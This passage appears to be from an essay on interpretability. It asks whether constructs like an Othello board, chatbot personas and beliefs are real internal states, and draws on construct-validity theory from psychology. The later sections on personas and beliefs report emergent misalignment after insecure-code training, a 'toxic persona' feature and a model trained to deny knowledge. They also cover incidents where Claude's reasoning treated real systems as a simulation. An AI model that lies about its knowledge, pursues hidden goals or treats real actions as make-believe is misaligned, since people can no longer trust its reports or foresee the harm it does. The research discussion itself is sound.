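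### Can either test overrule the other?

The evidence so far has been about internal structure for Othello and extrapolation for planetary forces. Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to Othello, using their own networks. They gave boards random labels, fine-tuned copies of the networks on them, and measured whether each copy made similar predictions for different move sequences that lead to the same board. They also fine-tuned the networks on three tasks with more natural labels: which colour has more discs on the whole board, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs on the edge. The table compares a transformer that had first learned to predict moves with one that started from random parameters.

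| Test | Random start | Trained on moves first |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB (same board, same label) | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| D-IB (different boards, different labels) | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Majority of discs (% correct) | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Balance of top and bottom (% correct) | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Balance of edges (% correct) | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Learning to predict moves was useless or harmful on the first two measures, but it helped with all three natural tasks, cutting errors on the first task from about 25% to 4%. Vafa and colleagues emphasise that, across their networks, better scores on the inductive bias probe went with better performance on these tasks. But for the transformer, the comparison with a random start suggests that training on moves taught it something useful about the board that the two scores did not capture.

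One reason for the low scores is that the copies tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for such pairs and 0.625 for other pairs of different boards, and all five kinds of network had a gap in the same direction. The network may still have encoded more than the legal moves. Because the final layers have to produce those moves, they may be easier to use in fine-tuning than the complete board.

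Similarly, a network can encode and use the board but still have a low R-IB, because a high R-IB requires the board to dominate what the fine-tuned copy learns. The network can also represent the order of the moves, the latest move and the discs that have just flipped, and a copy fine-tuned on 100 arbitrarily labelled examples could learn to rely on any of these instead. The test used 210 openings made up of the same moves in different orders, so a copy that relied on order or on the latest move would give different labels to the same board.

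The two kinds of test also differ in what they examine. The Othello edits test a network whose parameters stay fixed. Vafa and colleagues include fine-tuning in their test because they define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which takes a dataset and returns a way of making predictions. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) explains why this matters with an example of two systems that have the same map and the same method of finding routes. If both receive reports about a new place, one makes a new map and the other keeps the old one. Questions about the original place could not reveal this difference, because both systems would answer them identically. Wu applies the point to Othello-GPT, arguing that showing that a system uses a representation does not establish that it can acquire new ones.

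Conversely, a system that is bad at learning new tasks from a few examples may still have an accurate map and use it for the old ones. Vafa and colleagues, for example, gave three language models from 2025 the coordinates of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor, although all three could have stated Newton's law if asked. Fine-tuning also changes the network it is supposed to test. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this objection in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics".

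The evidence that Othello-GPT uses an encoded board to predict moves is therefore compatible with its poor score on the inductive bias probe and the finding that fine-tuned networks often generalise by something other than the board. The finding about fine-tuned networks matters more to anyone who wants to adapt a network to a new scientific problem, because it concerns what the network will do after more training.

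The tests can conflict over broader claims. Yetman, for example, thinks a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks. If "Othello-GPT represents the board" means that the board is available for any task that depends on it, repeated failures to learn such tasks would count against the claim, even if a probe can decode the board. For the orbit network, the failure to extrapolate is good evidence against a general, reusable concept of force. It is weaker evidence that no layer computes anything like force while predicting an orbit, because establishing that would require testing the network's internals.

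Researchers could connect the two by editing a network after fine-tuning it. For example, they could teach Othello-GPT to say which player has more discs, then change the encoded owner of one square in a close game. If the answer changed whenever the edit gave the other player more discs, the network would be using the same encoded board for the new task as for the old one. If the predicted moves changed but the answer did not, the network would still represent the board for predicting moves but would have learned to count discs in some other way.

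## When the variable is only a useful fiction

A variable is a useful fiction when it predicts a network's behaviour well but no internal state represents it. For example, the board position is a useful fiction for a tic-tac-toe program that looks up whole sequences of moves. Anyone who knows the position can usually predict the program's next move, but nothing inside the program represents the position.

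Psychologists have worked on this problem for much longer than machine learning researchers, because they explain behaviour by variables such as intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. The idea that such variables might be "useful fictions" is older still. *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity* describes the influence on this idea of the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger, and the lasting interest in two papers that Meehl co-wrote in 1948 and 1955.

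### Summaries and hypotheses

Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished intervening variables from hypothetical constructs. In *On the “Strength” of Behavior*, Simon, Bernardy and Cowie (2020) explain that a hypothetical construct has "surplus meaning" because it names an entity or process that may exist but that nobody has yet observed. An intervening variable has no surplus meaning because the observations define it completely.

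The expected value of a gamble is an intervening variable. A 50% chance of winning $10 has an expected value of $5, which we can calculate from those two numbers without assuming anything about the gambler. If we say that the gamble is attractive to someone, meaning that something in their psychology leads them to accept it, we are using a hypothetical construct, and we could be wrong.

People often mistake a description for an explanation. Suppose a pigeon pecks a key very frequently, and a psychologist says that its pecking response is strong. If "strong" just means "frequent", the strength of the response can't explain why the pigeon pecks so often. Simon and colleagues complain that psychologists often make this mistake with response strength.

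The count difference d in the two-machine example can be either kind of variable. A researcher can calculate d from the string without looking at the network, then use it to summarise the network's predictions, for instance by saying that "a" has a probability of 0.89 whenever d is 2. That summary could be perfectly accurate even if the network computed its predictions quite differently. It becomes a fiction only when someone treats it as a hypothesis about the network itself, namely that some number in the activations equals d and that later layers use that number.

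### Testing a construct by its predictions

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to show that a test measures a hypothetical construct when no fully trusted measure exists to compare it with. In their main example, test scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure how prone students are to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition.

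Further studies can help to decide whether the test in the example measures anxiety or ambition. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense other students think the person is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking. Patients with anxiety have higher average scores than other groups. But the scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, as they probably would if the test measured ambition. So a theory of anxiety can explain why the scores correlate with some things and not others.

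Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its nomological network, the laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. Adding a construct to a theory is justified if it leads to new laws that observations confirm, or if it reduces the number of laws needed to predict the same observations. Even then, the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

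A construct can also change as evidence comes in. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and verbal comparison correlate, and decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block-arranging test with mimed instructions turns out to measure the same thing. The researcher has to drop the verbal definition, much as the Othello researchers had to replace "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs".

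If the theory behind this method is vague, almost any new result will fit it. In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom thinks that most psychological theories are too loose to count as networks and calls them "nomological sketchwork". In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden propose a simpler standard. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This standard is hard to check, but it makes clear that a good set of correlations is only evidence that a test is valid.

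### Why a good fit is not enough

In an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) examine what a successful statistical model shows. They begin with the principle of local independence. Under this principle, a latent variable accounts for the correlations between observed variables if those correlations disappear once its value is fixed.

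The two machines satisfy this principle exactly. Each letter is "a" half the time, so if the letters were independent, 25% of strings would begin with "aa", but 41% do. Once we know which machine produced a string, knowing the first letter doesn't help us predict the second. Among machine A's strings, 81% begin with "aa" (0.9 × 0.9), and among machine B's, 1% do (0.1 × 0.1).

We know that the machines in this example exist, but in general a model's good fit does not show that its latent variable exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration by Wood, in which people tossed coins and the results were scored like test answers. The scores fitted a standard model of ability perfectly. Good fit also doesn't show what kind of variable is involved. A model with five continuous dimensions of personality predicts the same averages, variances and correlations as one with six distinct types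 of person.

Borsboom and colleagues' best-known argument is that even if intelligence explains why Einstein would score higher on a test than someone called John, it doesn't follow that intelligence is a cause at work in Einstein's head. They imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account doesn't mention intelligence, because the concept was meant to explain differences between people.

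They also describe simulations by Molenaar and colleagues in which each person followed a different model. Some people's answers depended on one latent variable and others' on two or more. A model with only one or two latent variables fitted the differences between people very well, even when it was wrong about most individuals.

Height is different because we know how to change it in one person, and the change has the same effect as a difference between people. Giving Einstein platform shoes helps him reach a high shelf, just as replacing him with a taller person would. Borsboom and colleagues leave open whether intelligence works this way, but they argue that a model of differences between people doesn't show that it does.

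Weinberger (2015) objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) accepts that this argument clearly sets out the strong assumptions behind latent-variable models. Whether or not Weinberger is right, comparing people is not enough to establish what happens within a person.

A probe has the same limitation, because it learns from differences between inputs. An intervention instead makes a change within a single run, like putting Einstein in the platform shoes. Researchers who study networks have a large advantage over psychologists here, because they can rerun the same network on the same input with only one thing changed.

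### Realists and their critics

Borsboom and colleagues defend realism about latent variables, the view that they exist whether or not anyone measures them. Suppose a test ranks John above Jane in intelligence. Measurement theory gives the probability that this ranking is wrong, but it can be wrong only if there is a correct ranking. Likewise, if BERT misclassified a sentence because it encoded "waltzes" as a verb, there must be some state that could have had the right value and didn't.

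Critics of realism sometimes object that claims about unobservable things can't be tested. Maxwell (1962), in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities*, answers with a story about a scientist, Jones, who explains disease by positing "crobes" too small to see. Nobody has yet imagined a microscope, so philosophers conclude that crobes are unobservable in principle. They are wrong, because what we can observe depends on our instruments. This objection hardly arises for neural networks, since anyone who runs one can read every activation. Realists instead have difficulty saying which of several closely related variables an activation stands for.

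The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a less strict view in a 1991 essay, *Real Patterns*. He argued that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the data. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, seem to move across the grid. The rule applies only to cells, but someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict the grid's future far more quickly than someone who calculates every cell, though with a few mistakes.

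By this standard, "the machine" is real in the two-machine network's behaviour, because one rule about the odds of machine A replaces a list of 1,024 predictions, one for each possible string of ten letters. The letter count replaces the list just as well. Dennett would accept this, since he allowed that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour without any further fact making one of them right. But the tic-tac-toe table would also pass his test, because the position summarises its play very efficiently. The test is therefore good for the behavioural claim but doesn't settle the internal one.

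An error theorist thinks that representational explanations of networks are false. The term comes from ethics, where J. L. Mackie argued that people making moral judgements try to state facts, but that there are no such facts. Everyone accepts that later layers respond only to the numbers in an activation. The error theorist argues from this that a complete account of why the network produced its output would include the numbers and the weights, but never what the numbers represent. The same number can also represent different things. If d is 2, the odds are 81 to 1 for machines with biases of 0.9 and 0.1, but 16 to 1 for Chedid's machines. Since the content can differ while the number stays the same, the content seems to play no causal role. The error theorist can add that researchers have a poor record of guessing what networks do, as with the network that added by Fourier transform. Saying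 that a network "represents" a board would then be convenient but false, like saying that the sun rises.

This argument would rule out too much, including explaining a burst pipe by the temperature. The movements of individual molecules explain the burst completely, but the pipe still burst because the water froze. Describing Othello-GPT's activations in terms of the board likewise identifies what many different activations have in common, and it allowed researchers to predict correctly how the model would respond to boards that no legal game can reach. An error theorist could accept all these predictions and object only to saying that the activations are "about" the board. That position is coherent, but it leaves very little for an experiment to decide. Error theory is more useful when applied to one variable at a time, since some representational explanations are certainly false.

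Pragmatists think that an interpretability claim only needs to be useful for some task. If a detector reliably finds a model's hidden misbehaviour, it doesn't matter to them whether the direction it uses represents an intention. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar attitude to the factors that psychologists extract from test scores, in which a good factor directly supports many inferences. Pragmatism has the merit of making researchers say what their claims are for.

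Borsboom and colleagues note the old objection that treating theories as mere tools leaves us with no idea why the tools work. Someone who doesn't know why a detector works can't tell when it will stop working. A pragmatist could reply that the task should include new kinds of input, deliberate edits and explanations of failures. That seems right, but a pragmatist with those requirements will run the same experiments as a realist.

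### What would make "the machine" more than a name

In the original two-machine example, we had no way to distinguish "the machine" from a letter count, because the letters were the only evidence about the machine. To tell them apart, we have to change the data so that the machine affects more than the letters.

Suppose each string now ends with a closing mark. Machine A uses "x" 80% of the time and "y" otherwise, and machine B does the reverse. After the single letter "b", the probability of machine A is 0.1. The next letter is therefore "a" with probability 0.18, or, if the string ends there, the mark is "x" with probability 0.26. After "aa", those last two probabilities are 0.89 and 0.79. If the network uses one state for both predictions, copying that state from a run on "aa" into a run on "b" should change both. If only the prediction of the next letter changes, the network calculates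 the two separately, and "the machine" is just our name for the two calculations.

An error in the state should also affect both predictions. After "aab", the correct probabilities are 0.82 for another "a" and 0.74 for a closing "x". If the network gives "a" a probability of only 0.18 because the state is −1 instead of 1, it should also give "x" a probability of 0.26, and correcting the state should fix both predictions. If only the prediction for "a" is wrong, the error arose somewhere else.

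A letter count could still pass both of these tests. To rule it out, we need evidence about the machine other than the letters. Suppose some strings begin with the opening mark from the first section, which favours one machine at odds of three to one. Each letter changes the odds by a factor of nine, and three is the square root of nine, so the mark provides half as much evidence as a letter. A researcher could locate the state using only strings without the mark, and then test it on strings that have one.

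After a mark favouring A followed by "b", the odds of machine A are 3 × 1/9, or one to three. A string that so far consists only of a mark favouring B gives the same odds, even though the letter count is −1 for the first string and 0 for the second.

| State located by the researcher | Effect of copying it from the second input into the first | Probability that the next letter is "a" |
|---|---|---|
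| All the evidence about the machine | None | Stays at 0.30 |
| Letter count only, with the mark stored elsewhere | Count changes from −1 to 0 | Rises from 0.30 to 0.70 |

If the probability stays at 0.30 here, and swaps between inputs with different odds change it as they should, the plain letter count no longer describes the state well. To describe the state as a weighted count instead, with a mark worth half a letter, we would have to add that weight as a separate fact, and do the same for every further kind of evidence. The hypothesis that the state tracks the machine gives all these weights in advance. Cronbach and Meehl thought that needing fewer separate assumptions in this way could justify a construct.

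The state would carry evidence about which machine is at work rather than the machine's identity, since the state still takes many values while the machine takes only two. A network could also fail the test and predict just as well by keeping the mark and the letters separate until the output, and for that network "the machine" would be a summary.

### Personas

Personas are a much less tidy construct that has become popular for explaining how chatbots behave. A language model first learns to predict text by and about many different people. In one example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to take account of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call simulated characters like these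 personas. They propose that later training, which turns the language model into a chatbot, mainly refines one persona, the Assistant, and that the Assistant's traits largely determine what the chatbot does.

On this view, training is like inferring which machine wrote a string, except that the candidates are characters rather than machines. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious, and that a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a conscientious one to write insecure code without being asked. One example of such code changes the odds to 99 to 50, and a second makes them about 25 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would probably write it, so the odds would hardly change.

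Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. This wider misbehaviour did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues think the literal claim that training only updates the probabilities of characters is somewhat too strong for the evidence. But a looser version of the claim predicts both the surprising misbehaviour and its absence when the prompts ask for insecure code.

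The behavioural evidence is weaker. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person wearing a navy blue blazer. Marks and colleagues take these as signs that the models simulate a human-like character. The blazer claim is hard to explain otherwise, but "our ancestors" is so common in popular science that a model could produce it without simulating anyone.

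There is also evidence from inside the networks. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active in models trained into broad misbehaviour. Misbehaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they suppressed it. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction, the "Assistant Axis", along which the Assistant lies near helpful professionals. Pushing activations away from that end made models respond as if they were not AI assistants. The axis also exists in models before any chatbot training.

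These results largely meet the requirement that one state serve several behaviours, since the same internal features affect both fiction and the chatbot's own replies. They also include interventions within a run, not only comparisons between characters. They are weaker at ruling out simpler variables. A feature for hostile language might explain much of what the "toxic persona" feature does, and a feature for a trait is not yet a character. A full persona would connect traits, so that changing the character's profession, for example, would also change what it knew and how it spoke. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from earlier training may be easier for researchers to find and interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

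The theory is most flexible in explaining errors. Language models have made mistakes that no competent person would make, such as saying 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare this to a story in which a character says water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. The line would count against the idea that the author was portraying a character only if it served some other purpose, such as a coded message. Marks and colleagues attribute most of the strange mistakes to the limits of the underlying network, which is the "author" in this comparison.

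This is plausible for counting letters, but the same reasoning could explain away almost any mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 once answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was combining two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who answers "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and one who is knowledgeable. That would be a good explanation if researchers found both traits in the activations and suppressing the first removed the wrong answer. Without such evidence, the persona only describes the mistake after the fact.

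### How much personas explain

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from the Assistant. On the "shoggoth" view, at one extreme, the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. On the "operating system" view, at the other, the network simulates characters as neutrally as the laws of physics govern people, and any goals belong to the characters. On a third view, a simple "router" chooses between personas and may in effect pursue a goal that none of them has. The Assistant could also be a role played by another persona, or a character in a story with its own direction, in which a helpful Assistant gradually becomes corrupt.

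One experiment shows why these readings are hard to separate. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message to continue. The message said that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, solving an easy probability problem or helping to poison a city's water supply, and it broke off just before the result. The model gave a probability of 88% to "heads", which meant the harmless task, and 1% to "tails". Over 50 versions of the test, the model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred as a chatbot, whereas the network before chatbot training was usually close to 50%.

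The model was continuing the user's words, not the Assistant's, which a strict version of the operating system view does not easily explain. But its defenders can say that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text. Defenders of the shoggoth view can say that the network has preferences of its own, and defenders of the story view can say that it expects events to turn out as the Assistant would like. All three views fit the result because none came with a prediction, made beforehand, of how large the effect should be or where it should stop.

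More specific versions can be tested. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is lying.

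A follow-up question could show whether the network was simulating a dishonest Alice or had switched to Bob. If the same reply also had to mention a well-known event from 2023, Alice would know about it and Bob wouldn't. Researchers could also take the state that selects the character from a run on an unrelated question and copy it into this one. If the network had switched to Bob, this should restore its knowledge of the Olympics. If it was already simulating Alice, copying her identity should change nothing. "The persona" would then help explain the network's behavior, and the answer would matter to anyone who relied on a lie detector.

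### Beliefs

Belief is an older construct with a clearer set of standards. As Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report them, Herrmann and Levinstein require four things of an internal state that counts as a belief:

- Accuracy: the state is generally correct on matters where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it fits with the system's other such states, for example by not treating a statement and its negation as both true.
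- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the system typically draws on it to produce its output.

Early truth probes failed on negated statements, as Levinstein and Herrmann showed for those of Azaria and Mitchell (2023). Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests that this happened because language models encode truth along two directions. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other separates them differently depending on whether they are negated.

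A small calculation shows how this could put a probe below chance. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation is tG + tnP, where G and P are perpendicular directions of length 1 and 2. On plain statements n is always +1, so a probe trained only on these will learn the combined direction G + P. Its score is then

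t × (1² + n × 2²),

which is 5t for plain statements and −3t for negated ones. The probe would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one.

The product tn also has a simple meaning, which is whether the statement would be true without the "not". "Paris is not in Germany" is true, but its tn is −1 because "Paris is in Germany" is false. For plain statements, which have no "not", tn is the same as the truth of the whole statement, so a probe trained only on them can't distinguish the two. A network might use tn to work out whether the whole statement is true, but tn isn't a belief in that statement.

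Friedman and Duede think that later studies, including Marks and Tegmark (2024) and Bao and colleagues (2025), may overcome many of the early problems. In large models, Marks and Tegmark found a clear linear structure for truth that carried over between datasets, and intervening on it could make a model treat a true statement as false or the reverse. This is decent evidence of accuracy and uniformity, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence of use less clear. Galeone and colleagues' study gives a reason for caution, because a direction in their model perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones but did not make the model refuse the questions about invented things.

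A direction could also track something that agrees with truth on most statements in a typical dataset, such as what experts generally believe or what sounds reasonable. Personas make it harder to tell what the direction tracks, because a network that continues the story about Linda may need to encode both that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know it. A probe trained on encyclopaedia-style sentences might track what is true in the text, what a reliable narrator would say, or what the current speaker thinks. Testing it on stories with mistaken narrators would help to distinguish these possibilities.

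Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Accepting something means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. Someone planning a building project may accept that it will cost as much as the highest estimate, to be safe. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same when the stakes change, whereas acceptance can depend on the stakes. A fairly coherent state that guides a model's actions could be either a belief or an acceptance.

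The distinction matters for cases like the July 2026 incidents, in which Claude's written reasoning described real systems as part of a simulation. The model might have had an internal state that wrongly classified the systems, or it might have been going along with the premise of the exercise. In the reruns, it mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. This shows some response to evidence, but either a firmly held belief or a working assumption could explain it.

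Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start from behaviour in a wide range of situations and combine it with work on internal mechanisms. They are right that a probe on one dataset is not enough. But behaviour alone can be ambiguous, since a cautious action can come from doubt or from high stakes. It would be better to measure the internal state while changing only the doubt or only the stakes. Suppose a model has to decide whether to delete a file that probably has a backup. If losing the file would do more harm, the model's belief that there is a backup should stay the same, even if it stops deleting files. If the evidence for the backup gets weaker, the belief should weaken too. Changing the internal state directly should also alter the model's decision, its answer to a question about the backup, and its plans for recovering the file.

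### Real for some inputs and a summary for others

A persona or belief can pass in some respects and fail in others. Borsboom and colleagues allow for something similar in psychology. They call a construct locally homogeneous if the same variable explains both the differences between people and the changes within each person, which they think might be true of mood. A construct is locally heterogeneous if its structure differs between people. Distress, for instance, might vary along one dimension in some people and several in others. A construct is locally irrelevant if it distinguishes people but explains no variation within any of them, as a completely stable trait would.

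We can ask the same question about a network, with inputs in place of people. Suppose a two-machine network has memorised a separate prediction for each of the 30 possible strings of one to four letters, and uses d only for longer ones. A simple formula based on d would describe its predictions perfectly at every length. But swapping d would change the predictions only for strings of five letters or more, because for shorter strings the network would use the memorised predictions, which d merely summarises.

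An average can hide this. If half the test strings are short, swaps will have half the predicted effect on average, because the network uses the variable fully on some strings and not at all on others. The average would be the same in a network where every swap has half the predicted effect, perhaps because there is a second copy of d. To tell these networks apart, researchers have to report the effect for each kind of input.

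Personas seem to have limits of this kind. When researchers asked a chatbot to repeat one word many times, it eventually produced text that resembled its training data. Claude Opus 4.5 continued what looked like a computer program when given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets. Marks and colleagues accept that in such cases the network is no longer simulating the Assistant. The Assistant's traits might therefore explain ordinary conversations well without explaining these outputs at all.

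A network can also use a variable in some layers but not others. BERT's middle layers seemed to make some use of phrase boundaries that its output layer did not need. Similarly, a network might use a truth direction in the layers that compute whether a statement is correct, and the direction might remain in later layers that no longer use it.
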